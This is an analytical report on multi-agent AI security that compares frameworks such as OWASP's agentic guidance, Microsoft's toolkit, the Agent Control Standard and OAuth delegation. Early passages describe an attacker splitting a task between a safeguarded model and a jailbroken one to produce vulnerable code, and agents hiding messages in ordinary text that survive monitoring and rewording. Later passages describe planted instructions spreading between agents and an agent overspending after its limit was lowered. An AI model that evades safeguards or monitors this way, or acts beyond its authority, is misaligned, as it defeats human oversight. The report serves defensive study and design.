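People can combine AI models to complete a harmful task that each model usually fails at alone. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Jones and colleagues (2024) tried to produce vulnerable code with two models. They used Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, and a version of Llama 2 70B that was less capable but had its safeguards bypassed. Each model succeeded less than 3% of the time alone. When the researchers gave Opus the difficult but innocent-looking parts and Llama the rest, the success rate was 43%.

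This experiment includes the comparison with single models that Yang and colleagues found missing from most studies. A filter on Opus would have struggled because the requests it received looked harmless. But an attacker split up the task, so the two models did not start working together on their own. One of them was also unsafe to begin with and was just too weak to do the whole job. Both models are now old, and the result does not show how often current agents would combine like this during ordinary work.

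### The research programme on multi-agent security

Schroeder de Witt and his co-authors want the security of interacting agents to become a field of its own, which they call multi-agent security. The name goes back to a 2023 workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They argue that researchers cannot predict what a group will do by studying its agents in isolation. Agents may hold different private information, a network can amplify a small disturbance, and shared files or memory can be used both to coordinate and to attack. The group may also come to behave like an agent in its own right.

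Schroeder de Witt and colleagues want to describe the threats that the structure of multi-agent systems makes possible before those threats become common, while designers can still change the protocols. Many of the threats they list therefore come from theory or laboratory studies. The open problems include tracing where data came from, designing secure protocols, containing failures and working out which agent caused them.

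Most group controls could not handle agents that hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Some ways of hiding them are undetectable in theory, even to an overseer who reads everything. Rewording every message to block these hidden messages can disrupt the agents' work, and some hidden channels still survived it in tests. The tests used ChatDev, a system of agents that write software together. Without rewording, 15 of 50 attempts to build a game succeeded, compared with 4 with simple rewording and 3 with rewording that took account of the context.

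For threats that monitoring might miss, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recommend limits on permissions, resources and shared state, so that the worst case stays tolerable even if nobody detects the collusion. Their position is close to that of the advocates of established controls, except that they would set the limits according to what the whole group could do.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, catalogues risks that include failures without an attacker. In one of its experiments, which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also describe, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions that the model could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite might look acceptable alone, but the errors accumulated. The experiment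 is weaker evidence about groups than it seems, because one agent rewriting the same article eight times could produce the same decline.

Yang and colleagues focus on information that is lost as agents pass messages to each other. For example, a customer might write on a claim form that an assessor approved the repair. If a summary then shortens "the customer says the assessor approved it" to "the assessor approved it", the payment agent no longer has any record that the statement came from the customer, even if every message had the right format and an authorised sender. Yang and colleagues also cite work in which truthful reports led a group to a false belief, which a filter for false statements would not prevent. In their account, the same arrangement of agents can raise or lower the security risk, depending on the models, their roles and what the system has to protect.

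Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute consider single-agent controls a necessary baseline, but one that is far from solved. They warn of failures that no single organisation can control. They also warn that a population of agents could acquire abilities that no single agent has and that nobody authorised.

### Whether this is ordinary distributed-systems security

A sceptic can accept the composition argument and reply that engineers have long dealt with the problem. Spera himself notes that security researchers have studied for decades how attackers gain power by combining permissions. Engineers can also build systems that tolerate hostile members. Byzantine fault tolerance, for example, lets a group of computers agree on a result even if a limited share of them send false messages. On this view, companies need people who know distributed systems, not a new field.

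Schroeder de Witt and colleagues respond that the older methods assume fixed protocols, while agents often communicate in free text. A conventional payment program reads the amount from one field and, unless it has a bug, cannot treat a customer's comment as a command. A language model has no firm boundary between data and instructions, so any text one agent sends another can change what the second agent does, and a planted instruction can spread through a group. Structured messages restore part of the boundary but remove some of the flexibility that companies use agents for.

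Shared weaknesses are a second difference. The classic Byzantine methods work only if fewer than a third of the members are faulty. If ten agents run on the same model, one misleading document may fool all ten, so having more of them adds little protection. Ordinary computers that run the same operating system have this problem too, so the difference is one of degree. Yang and colleagues point out that any guarantee based on a share of members is further complicated when agents can start other agents, because the number of members changes during the task and someone has to decide which of them count.

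The risk from speed is less new. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash by reacting to temporary imbalances, though they did not cause it. Language models change the kind of work that can go wrong this fast. An insurer's clerks might notice over lunch that a surprising number of claims name the same bank account, while two agents could pay hundreds of those claims before anyone checked.

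The sceptic is right that the logic is old, and so are many of the remedies, such as shared limits, checks on who delegated a task and records of where data came from. These older methods are weakest where they depend on parts with known, fixed behaviour. A company can still use them to restrict which agents communicate and what each can do, but they offer much less assurance about how an agent will respond to messages.

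## How far the controls now offered for multi-agent systems act on more than one agent

Companies that want to control a group of agents can choose among many frameworks and products. Critics say that most of these would work the same way on a single agent. The removal test can check this for any control, as long as it is clear what the control observes and can stop.

### A comparison of sixteen security frameworks

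In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) checked how well sixteen security frameworks cover 193 threats to multi-agent systems. They wrote the paper for Crew Scaler, an organisation seeking non-profit status, in reply to NIST's request for information about agent security.

The researchers used a language model to identify most of the threats. They first described how multi-agent systems work in 86 chapters, on topics from communication protocols to human approval. They then had the model look for threats in each component and explain why each threat differed from the known risks of "singular, stateless AI systems". One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed the roughly 1,700 candidates for plausibility. The final list has nine categories: tool use, data leaks, planted instructions, false identities or origins,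 poisoned memory, unpredictable behaviour, exploitation of trust, weaknesses in timing and monitoring, and workflow design.

A framework scored 1 on a threat if it offered minimal guidance, 2 if its guidance was moderate or indirect, and 3 if it gave a direct and specific mitigation. A score of 2 or 3 counted as coverage. The table shows the four highest-scoring frameworks and two that scored lower. Some figures in the last column were calculated by subtraction.

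| Framework | Threats covered | Threats with a direct mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| Generative AI toolkit of the US Defense Department's AI office (CDAO) | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |
| AI Accountability Framework of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | 40.9% | 0% |
| Responsible AI Guidelines of the US Defense Innovation Unit | 6.2% | 0% |

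Even the best framework had a direct mitigation for only 28 of the 193 threats. Every framework scored 1 or lower on the same five threats. Three of these involve planning methods that a single agent can use. Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible sequences of actions, can leak data or produce unpredictable plans. Hierarchical task networks, which break a goal into smaller tasks, can also produce unpredictable plans. The fourth threat is the exploitation of efforts to save resources. The fifth is "other multi-agent trust exploitation risks", a leftover category that no framework could be expected to address by name.

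The study is a poor guide to whether controls act on more than one agent, although its results seem to support the critics. One reason is that its baseline is a stateless system. A single agent with tools and a long-term memory is not stateless, so a threat to its memory could make the list without a second agent. One listed threat is malicious code that captures a reviewer's keystrokes and triggers an unintended approval. Another is an attacker who lowers a setting in a search index so that searches return worse results. A second agent could make either threat more damaging, but both can happen to an agent working alone. The study's explanations are also weak evidence, because a model told to explain why a threat is specific to groups will usually produce a reason.

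A document can also score well without containing any controls. GAO's framework was scored as covering 79 threats because it requires organisations to monitor their systems and hold someone accountable, although Nguyen and colleagues describe it as having no specific technical controls. A 2023 framework from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, covers 50.8% of the threats but has no guidance on prompt injection or on agents exploiting one another's trust. The CDAO toolkit came joint second, yet the researchers list multi-agent threats among its gaps, including prompts that spread from agent to agent like a computer worm. A framework can therefore cover 62% of a list of multi-agent threats and still be weakest on the threats that require more than one agent.

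The paper's abstract also claims that no framework covers a majority of any category. That cannot be right, because one framework covers 65.3% of the whole list and so must cover more than half of at least one category. A chart in the paper supports the narrower claim that the average score across all sixteen frameworks is below 1.6 in every category. A disclaimer describes the threats as plausible attacks derived from analysis, not necessarily confirmed vulnerabilities.

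The category closest to the critics' concern is trust exploitation, where the average score was 1.369, the third lowest of the nine categories. MITRE ATLAS scored highest there, at 2.09, but it is a catalogue of attack techniques, and Nguyen and colleagues found it stronger at identifying threats than at defending a running system. The individual measures in the framework that scored highest overall show more clearly what a company would be expected to build.

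### What OWASP recommends for communication between agents

OWASP is an open community best known for its ranked lists of software security risks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, introduced the community's list for AI agents, which draws on hundreds of contributors. Two of the ten entries, insecure inter-agent communication and cascading failures, are mainly about groups of agents. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises the first as the spoofing, interception or manipulation of messages between agents, and the second as a single fault that spreads until it affects the whole system.

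In their announcement, Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that OWASP's ten risks are not theoretical, and they name a real incident for six of them. They name none for the two risks that involve groups of agents. OWASP's evidence is therefore stronger for the single-agent risks, though this does not show that group incidents never happen.

OWASP has nine guidelines for preventing insecure communication between agents. Velida's *Preventing Insecure Inter-Agent Communication in AI Agents* works through them with sample code for Biotrackr, his health-tracking app. Biotrackr has one agent, so he imagines a version with three: an orchestrator, an agent that fetches health records and an agent that gives advice.

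The table below applies the removal test to the parts of five of these guidelines. It also includes message schemas, which Nguyen and colleagues list among OWASP's measures for the same risk. As before, cutting the link means the insurer's payment agent receives the same claim record from a web form instead of the triage agent.

| Measure | With the link cut | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection on which both sides prove their identity | Protects the connection to the web form | Per-agent |
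| Digital signature on each message | Verifies any sender that has a key | Per-agent |
| One-time numbers and time limits, to reject repeated messages | Rejects a repeated web request | Per-agent |
| Approved protocol versions and operations | Works exactly as before | Per-agent |
| Padded messages and irregular timing, to hide patterns in traffic | Works exactly as before | Per-agent |
| Message schema | Works exactly as before | Per-agent |
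| Comparison of an instruction before and after agents pass it on | Has no earlier version to compare | Interaction |
| Record of past messages that all recipients share, to catch one reused elsewhere | Falls apart into separate records | Group |

Six of the eight measures are per-agent controls. Velida more or less concedes this, since he recommends the main ones for any distributed system, with or without AI. He compares the protection against repeated messages to the tokens that websites use to block forged requests, except that the client is another agent instead of a browser.

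These six are relabelled controls by definition, since OWASP offers them for communication between agents. That criticism is a little unfair here, though, because an agent working alone has no messages from other agents to protect. The risk is specific to groups, although the controls are also used elsewhere. A company that connects two agents needs to authenticate them, even if the technique is old.

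All six measures establish who sent a message and that it arrived unchanged, but not whether its content is right. Adversa AI's *Cascading failures in agentic AI*, a security vendor's guide, gives an invented example in which a user asks to transfer $100 and a planning agent changes the amount to $1,000. The next agent prepares the larger transfer. A compliance agent checks the original amount and approves the larger transfer, and a risk agent accepts that approval. Every message in this chain could have a valid signature even though the amount is wrong.

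Comparing the instruction at both ends of the chain, which OWASP calls "intent-diffing", would catch this error. It requires a record of the user's original request and has to follow that request through several handoffs. The corresponding check in Velida's code is much simpler. It confirms that a reply contains the type of data the orchestrator requested and is not suspiciously long, and it would work equally well on a reply from a database. The guideline therefore recommends an interaction control, while the sample code implements a per-agent one. Velida acknowledges that automated comparison of intent is still missing.

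His code also shows that a control can be present without working. The code is a tutorial sketch, not a product, but an auditor using a checklist would credit it with both signed messages and replay protection. Each message contains a signature, a one-time number and a timestamp, but the signature covers only the message text and a hash of the conversation. An attacker inside the network who captured a message could therefore attach a new number and the current time, and the message would pass every check. The code also stores a fingerprint of each message to detect its reuse in another context, but it never compares new messages with the stored fingerprints.

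### What OWASP recommends against cascading failures

OWASP's definition of cascading failures, as quoted by Adversa AI, concerns "the propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin", so a control for this risk might be expected to act on several agents. The recommended measures include isolation boundaries, rate limits, circuit breakers and tests of multi-step plans, according to a summary by Aikido, another security vendor. Whether each of these four acts on one agent or several depends on how a company builds it.

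A rate limit is a per-agent control if each agent has its own allowance, and a group control if the agents share one. A circuit breaker, which is software that stops sending requests to a service after repeated failures, can also be either. It usually tracks the calls made by one program. If a triage agent keeps getting errors from a payment agent, the triage agent's breaker cuts the connection, just as it would if the payment agent were an ordinary database. A breaker that added up errors from every agent and halted them all would be a group control.

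An isolation boundary around each agent is an ordinary sandbox. A boundary that lets agents message others in their own department but not those in another is an interaction control, because it depends on who is communicating with whom. The same distinction applies to testing, although testing is an assurance activity. Evaluators can run one agent's plan alone, or run it with all the agents that would carry it out to see how far an error spreads.

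A company could follow all of this advice and build either four controls on the group or only per-agent controls. Whether it has controls for its agents as a group depends on what each limit counts and what each breaker stops.

Even OWASP's guidance on multi-agent systems has some gaps. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) proposes additions to an earlier OWASP guide, which it criticises for treating invented facts as isolated events, when one agent's invention can become another agent's input. It also adds a threat it calls context confusion, in which one agent has to work with text from several others that have different roles. For example, an agent that verifies claims on a message board has to keep track of which agent wrote what. None of the six per-agent measures in the table would do this for it, because all the messages could be authentic.

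### The Agent Control Standard

OWASP has also taken on the Agent Control Standard (ACS), a technical standard meant to help companies enforce rules while agents are running. OWASP (2026) announced the donation on 2 September. Version 0.1.0 had appeared on 27 May, according to Pillar Security's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, a post by one of the contributors.

Agent platforms differ in where, if anywhere, they let outside software intervene. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes a common set of hooks, which are points where the platform pauses and consults a policy before continuing. A company could then write a policy once and use it on several platforms. According to BriefGlance's *New Open Standard Aims to Tame Autonomous AI Agents for Enterprise Use*, a hook is triggered when an agent receives input, calls an external tool, executes code or stores a memory.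 A component called a guardian agent checks the proposed action against the policy and returns a verdict.

Each of the four events happens to a single agent. When the triage agent sends a claim to the payment agent, the payment agent's hook runs because input has arrived, just as it would for input from a web form. In this basic form, ACS is a well-designed way to attach controls to individual agents.

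ACS could also support rules that take other agents into account. Pillar Security mentions optional layers, including one that tracks where data came from. With that information, a guardian could see that an account number came from a customer's claim form two agents earlier and refuse the payment. A company might also connect several agents to one guardian and have it keep a running total of their spending. But ACS only provides the point where a rule can intervene, so someone still has to write these rules.

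According to a roadmap in a copy of the ACS repository, the first version would record activity over A2A, a protocol through which agents communicate, and only the third version would be able to deny or modify A2A messages. The copy may not match the project's current plans. Recording first makes sense because a guardian can record a message without changing the protocol, while blocking one requires both agents' software to handle a refusal.

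The standard itself is still close to a proposal on the maturity scale. It is at version 0.1.0 and has no effect until platforms implement its hooks, and nobody can measure how well it works before then.

### Microsoft's toolkit and two other vendors

Microsoft is a useful test case because it has matched the features of AGT, its toolkit for governing agents, to OWASP's list. The next table lists seven features from Microsoft's *OWASP COMPLIANCE*, plus the toolkit's policy layer. Everything in the two middle columns is Microsoft's own claim.

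| Feature | What it observes | What it can do | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate memory for each agent | Which agent requests which memory | Refuse access | Per-agent |
| Read-only policy area | Attempts to change the policy | Refuse the change | Per-agent |
| Injection filter | Phrases typical of planted instructions | Block the text | Per-agent |
| Personal-data filter | Personal data in an agent's context | Redact it | Per-agent |
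| Cross-Model Verification Kernel | A claim in an agent's context, and how several models judge it | Detect poisoned context | Per-agent |
| Encrypted channels between agents | The two ends of a connection | Keep outsiders from reading messages | Per-agent |
| Inter-Agent Trust Protocol | The agent at the other end | Establish trust between the two | Interaction, if trust depends on the pair |
| Agent Control Specification | One agent's input, model, tool calls, tool results and output | Return a verdict that the host software applies | Per-agent |

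Seven of the eight are per-agent controls, one may be an interaction control, and none is a group control. That count overstates how common relabelling is, because Microsoft offers only the encrypted channels and the trust protocol specifically for communication between agents. Most of the others guard against poisoned memory and context, which can also affect an agent working alone.

The encrypted channels are the clearest relabelled control in the table. They use the Signal protocol, which people already rely on for private messaging and which would protect the payment agent's connection to any other program equally well. The trust protocol is harder to classify. If it only confirms which agent is calling, it is an identity check, which is a per-agent control. If it lets the payment agent accept a claim from the triage agent but not a request to change a customer's bank details, it depends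 on the relation between the two agents and is an interaction control.

The Cross-Model Verification Kernel uses several models to examine one agent's context. It is not a group control, because the models giving second opinions are not agents with their own tasks. The check would continue unchanged if the company disconnected all its other agents.

The policy layer, the Agent Control Specification, shares the abbreviation ACS with OWASP's standard but is separate from it. Microsoft introduces it by pointing to failures that emerge across agent workflows, but according to *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, a policy written in it covers one agent's loop, from input through model and tools to output. At each checkpoint, the host software assembles a snapshot, and the policy can use only the information in it. If the host recorded in the snapshot which agent had delegated the task, the same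 policy layer could enforce an interaction control.

The policy layer counts as shipped on the maturity scale. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* lists software kits for Python, Node.js, .NET and Rust. CrewAI, whose framework companies use to build multi-agent systems, endorses the specification and welcomes an open standard for guardrails, but its endorsement is not evidence that the guardrails stop attacks.

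Two other vendors' designs have a similar emphasis. Nguyen and colleagues describe Google's approach as fixed rules outside the model, combined with classifiers and with models that examine an agent's plan before it acts. All of these check one agent's requests or plans, although the classifiers can also read text that came from another agent. OpenAI's Codex, in the version that Lyu and colleagues studied, does not start sub-agents until the user permits it. That setting comes closer to governing a group because it determines whether one forms, but it is still a per-agent control by the removal test because, like an allow-list, it blocks a single action by a single agent.

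Three vendors are too few to show how common relabelling is across the market, and companies such as AWS and Anthropic may offer more group controls than these examples suggest. The pattern may still be similar elsewhere, because products that follow OWASP's communication guidelines will draw on a list of mostly per-agent controls. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that AWS and Microsoft products refer to OWASP's agentic threats and mitigations or build them in.

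### How much per-agent controls can do for a group

A vendor of these controls could accept the classifications above but question whether they matter, because a fault has to pass through individual agents to spread, so a good check on every agent will also slow its spread through the group.

Controls on individual agents can often solve problems that exist only because there are several agents. Nguyen and colleagues describe twenty agents that all log in to a database with the same password. If one of them runs a suspicious query on salaries, the company cannot tell from the log whether it was the HR assistant, the analyst or the payroll agent. Giving each agent its own credentials, a basic per-agent control, can fix this. Similarly, if Microsoft's separate memory areas work as described, they would have separated the agents that unknowingly shared a data store in the experiment by Abrahamsson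 and colleagues.

A per-agent control can even stop two agents from driving each other to extremes. In another invented example from Adversa AI, a pricing agent raises the price when stock looks low, and an inventory agent orders less when the price goes up. The pricing agent misreads 1,100 units as 1,000 and raises the price from $100 to $103. The inventory agent then cuts its order, so stock actually falls, and the pricing agent raises the price to $108. After ten rounds the price is $298. If the company had required a person to approve any price above $110, the spiral would have stopped soon after the second increase, and no software would have needed to recognise that the two agents were reacting to each other.

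The approval rule would work only because someone had thought about how far a price should be allowed to move. It also leaves the cause in place, so if the person sees low stock and approves the increase, the spiral continues.

Checks at every link also tend to miss the same text. Suppose a filter misses one planted instruction in ten, and a claim has to pass three filters before it reaches the bank account. If the filters fail independently, about one planted instruction in a thousand gets through. But a company will usually install the same filter three times, and text that gets past the first copy will probably get past the others, so the rate could stay near one in ten. Three different filters would catch more, but the company would have to maintain all of them.

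Checks that each look at only one agent miss some harms, however many copies a company installs. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants to run up costs with a hundred calls to an expensive tool. The pattern is obvious if one agent makes all the calls, but no agent stands out if ten agents make ten calls each. A limit of twenty calls per agent would stop the attack if it came from one agent, but not if it were spread across ten. A shared limit would stop it in both cases without a tighter limit on each agent, as with the purchasing agents that overloaded a supplier's server.

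The charge of relabelling is largely right for OWASP's guidelines on communication and partly right for Microsoft's toolkit. It is weaker as a criticism of the controls, because most of them address real weaknesses and a company should usually have them in place before it builds anything more elaborate. Relabelling does harm when a buyer takes "multi-agent" on a label to mean that the product will detect what the agents are doing together.

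### Evidence from use

Neither side has much evidence from running systems. The most impressive figure in this material comes from a vendor's own experiments with a per-agent control. Microsoft researchers marked text from outside sources with special characters so that a model could tell it apart from instructions. According to Nguyen and colleagues, this cut the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2%. Applied between agents, the technique might help the payment agent treat the triage agent's message as data, but the experiments tested how models handle outside text and don't show how it would perform along a chain of agents.

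Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, has put OWASP's proposed agent naming service into production. OWASP counted more than 10,000 downloads of its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications within two days. Both facts are evidence of adoption, but neither shows whether anyone prevented an incident.

That 2026 list draws on incident data, which makes it the best available hint about where the damage occurs. OWASP compared its experts' judgement with thousands of incidents. According to Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, a supporter of the project, the two agreed most clearly on excessive agency, which means giving a system more tools or permissions than it should have. Excessive agency now ranks third on the list, which supports the view that companies should first limit what each agent can reach. But the list covers language-model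 applications in general, and OWASP's announcement does not say how many of the incidents involved more than one agent. That count would show how much of the recorded harm could have got past controls on individual agents.

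## Whether permissions stay limited when agents delegate to other agents

Limiting what each agent can access does little good if an agent can ask another with more access to act for it. When an insurer's triage agent hands a claim to the payment agent, the system has to determine how much authority comes with the request. Engineers worked on this problem long before language models, and they have good ways to narrow a permission as it passes between programs. Withdrawing a permission once a task is running is much harder, and so is establishing that a request serves the user's intended purpose.

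### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file of its own, so Tymshare had given it permission to write anywhere in the compiler's home directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

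Hardy blames the compiler's having authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, with no way to indicate which one it was using. He doesn't blame the customer's request or the code that wrote the output. Fixing this with a list of forbidden file names would have required a new entry for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two.

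Hardy's remedy is a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a thing and grants permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct output there. Hardy's employer had built an operating system on this idea, so his praise for the system's speed and small size deserves some caution, but his diagnosis of the problem does not depend on that praise.

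The same thing can happen between agents if the receiving agent treats every request as authorized. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to this, because developers generally do not train them to question the authority behind a prompt. Suppose the triage agent, which is not allowed to make payments, sends the payment agent a message to pay $9,000 to an account. As with the allow-list in the earlier example, the payment agent passes every check that looks at it alone. An agent that lacks a permission can also start a new agent that has it.

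Hardy's remedy also applies here. The payment agent would have no general permission to pay. It could use only the authority sent with the request, and the triage agent could attach only authority that someone had given it. The $9,000 message would then fail, however convincing its wording.

### How much authority to pass on

Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing authority at every handoff. As a rule, a delegate should receive only the permissions that its delegator holds and its task needs, both conditions being required, with the earliest expiry time that applies. Its spending limit should be the smaller of the delegator's limit and the amount the task needs.

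Suppose a claims manager tells an orchestrator to settle claim 318, and the orchestrator starts a sub-agent to get an assessor's report.

| | Task needs | Permissions held | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims manager | | Read all claims; order reports up to $1,000; pay up to $10,000 | 17:00 |
| Orchestrator | Read claim 318; order reports up to $500; pay up to $4,000 on claim 318; finish by 16:00 | All of these | 16:00 |
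| Sub-agent | Read claim 318; order reports up to $800; email the customer; finish by 16:30 | Read claim 318; order reports up to $500 | 16:00 |

The sub-agent cannot email the customer because the orchestrator does not have that permission to pass on. Its spending limit and expiry also drop to the orchestrator's. No agent in the chain can receive a permission that the claims manager lacks, however many agents the insurer adds.

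Narrowing permissions is an interaction control because it depends on who delegated the task. A shared budget is still needed, since an orchestrator with a $500 limit could start ten sub-agents with a $500 limit each, allowing them to spend $5,000 in total.

A person or a model also has to decide which permissions the task needs. If the orchestrator's model does this and lists every permission the orchestrator has, the intersection removes nothing. The claims manager's limits still hold, but the sub-agent has more access than its job requires.

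### Exchanging one token for another

Companies often manage such permissions with OAuth, a family of standards that lets one program use another on a person's behalf. The program presents a token, a digital pass that represents what it may do. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define how a program can exchange a token it has received for a new one:

1. The agent sends an authorisation server the token that identifies the person it is acting for. It can add a second token that identifies the agent itself.
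2. It can specify which service it wants to use and which permissions it wants there.
3. The server checks the tokens against its policy and, if it agrees, issues a new token, which may carry fewer permissions.

If the agent sends only the person's token, it impersonates the person, and the service cannot tell them apart. If it also sends its own token, the new token can name both. Naming both is better for agents, because if a log shows only the claims manager's name, readers cannot tell which agent made a payment. Reid and colleagues therefore advise against running agents under their principals' credentials.

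The new token can also list earlier agents in the chain. Its `act` field names the current actor, and another `act` field nested inside it names the previous one. In the insurer's case, the token would name the claims manager as the person represented, the sub-agent as the current actor and the orchestrator as an earlier one.

The standard forbids a service from using this list to check the whole chain. When deciding on access, the service must consider only the token's main contents and the current actor; earlier actors are "informational only". The bank could therefore have a rule that the payment agent may act for the claims manager, but it could not use the list to refuse a payment on the grounds that the request came through an agent that reads claim forms from the public. An insurer needs that information to apply Meta's Rule of Two to connected agents. The insurer could still put a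 rule against such requests in its own authorisation server, which may decline to issue a token.

The restriction makes some sense, because services have little reason to trust the list under the standard. The standard does not require each agent to sign its own step. The server must check that the person's token and the agent's token are each valid, but it does not have to check that they belong to the same task. An optional field, `may_act`, partly addresses this gap by naming who may act for the person.

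Narrowing permissions is also optional. Jones and colleagues suggest restricted permissions and short lifetimes to prevent abuse but require neither. A company that wants the intersection rule has to write it into its server's policy.

### Tokens that can only lose permissions

Macaroons, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, are access tokens with a built-in way to narrow the permissions they grant. They use HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a text to produce a code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, or work out the key from the code.

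The service that will accept the macaroon starts with a secret key *K* and computes *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier). To add a restriction *c*₁, such as "claim 318 only", the holder computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁) and passes on the restriction and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. The next holder can add *c*₂, such as "reports up to $500", by computing *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₂). The service knows *K*, so it can recompute the series and enforce every restriction. To remove *c*₂, a sub-agent would need *s*₁, which it cannot compute from *s*₂.

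An orchestrator can narrow a macaroon without contacting a server, which helps if it starts hundreds of sub-agents. However, no server records the delegation, and anyone who obtains a copy of a basic macaroon can use it. An orchestrator could also pass its own macaroon to a sub-agent unchanged, so the software that starts sub-agents has to add the restrictions.

### A limit that changes during the task

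These measures decide what an agent may do when it receives a task, but its permissions may change later. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a company authorises a procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. The agent negotiates with a supplier's agent in an online marketplace for several days. Partway through, the person responsible realises they meant $10,000 and lowers the limit in the company's access system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. Because the supplier is a separate company, the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

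Suppose the agreed price was $15,000. The controls discussed so far would have had very different effects.

| Control | Effect on the $15,000 purchase |
|---|---|
| Unique identity for the agent | None, since the right agent is buying |
| Narrowing when the task starts | None, since the limit was still $20,000 |
| Record of earlier actors | None, though it may help an investigation |
| Token that expires every hour | Stops the purchase if the agent has to renew the token after the change and the server applies the new limit |
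| Check of the current limit at the moment of purchase | Stops the purchase |
| Cooling-off period | Lets the company cancel, if someone notices in time |

Checking the current limit at the moment of purchase is the control that reliably prevents the failure. A service that only confirmed that the token was genuine and unexpired could accept one for $20,000 even if the current limit were lower. The purchasing software should also perform the check itself. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent seek confirmation before the final deal, but a model might skip that step.

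This is a per-agent control under the removal test because it would work the same way if the supplier were a person. It compares one agent's purchase with that agent's current limit. An ordinary check would have prevented this failure, even though it happened between two agents.

In a longer chain, the software would have to find the lowest current limit among everyone involved, which makes the check an interaction control. Suppose the procurement agent had delegated the negotiation to a sub-agent with its own $20,000 token. Lowering the procurement agent's limit would not change the sub-agent's token, because token exchange does not closely link the new token to the old one. Jones and colleagues note that passing on a cancellation may be desirable but is not a general feature of the protocol. The software would also need a reliable record of the chain, but token exchange gives services only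 the list they are not allowed to use for access decisions. A company can keep its own record in its authorisation server, but it has to build that feature itself.

Short token lifetimes limit the damage only if no token can outlast the one it was exchanged for. Suppose each token lasts an hour, and the server checks only the token it receives. The claims manager's token starts at 9:00, and the manager loses the underlying permission at 9:01. The orchestrator exchanges the token at 9:59, and the sub-agent exchanges the orchestrator's token at 10:58. The sub-agent can then keep working until 11:58, almost three hours after the permission ended. Under the earliest-expiry rule, all three tokens would expire at 10:00. Long tasks would then need regular renewals from the top of the chain, and a sub-agent still running after its orchestrator stopped would lose its permissions when the original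 token expired.

Reid and colleagues go further and want agents that are already working to be interrupted when their permissions change. In their example, a check at the moment of purchase would block the deal, but the agent could first spend days negotiating a price it was no longer allowed to pay. There is little evidence on how well such interruptions would work. Yang and colleagues point out that many studies keep the conditions of an attack the same for a whole run, while deployed systems may start agents and delegate or revoke authority midway.

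### What the two main protocols require

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. An MCP server offers a tool, such as access to a database, and an agent uses that tool through software called an MCP client. Developers download MCP's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the announcement of the protocol's July release (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

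Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. A server that supports it over the web should follow these rules:

- Every request must carry a token.
- The server must reject any token that was not issued for it.
- The server must not pass the client's token on to another service.

The last two rules block one kind of confused deputy by preventing a tool server from using a token meant for one service at another. They do not settle how the server should act for the user when it needs another service to finish the job. In May, *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, said that every enterprise integration was improvising here and mentioned an open request for explicit support. The July rules still do not list token exchange among their underlying standards.

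The rules also define no separate role for an agent that delegates to another. If an orchestrator and its sub-agents share one client and one token, the server cannot use the token to identify which of them made a request.

Permissions can also grow during a task. If an agent tries something its token does not allow, the server can name the missing permission. The client should then request a new token with that permission and all those it requested before. An agent that starts by reading files and later needs to change one may therefore keep permission to change files for the rest of the task. The authorisation server can refuse the request, but by default permissions widen. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that oversees MCP, presents this as support for long tasks whose needs change.

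Two features of the July release could help with checks made when an agent acts. Requests now carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can block a call to a payment tool without reading the rest of the request, although the header doesn't include the payment amount. A server can also respond to a call by asking for more information. In the Model Context Protocol announcement, the database company Supabase welcomes this as a way to get the user's confirmation before a query deletes data.

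The Model Context Protocol (MCP) extension *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* lets a company use its identity provider, the system that manages staff accounts, to control centrally which servers employees can reach. mcp.directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained* (2026) describes how the identity provider exchanges an employee's login for an intermediate token, which the client then trades for one that the MCP server accepts. The extension became stable on 18 June, and InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta have adopted it.

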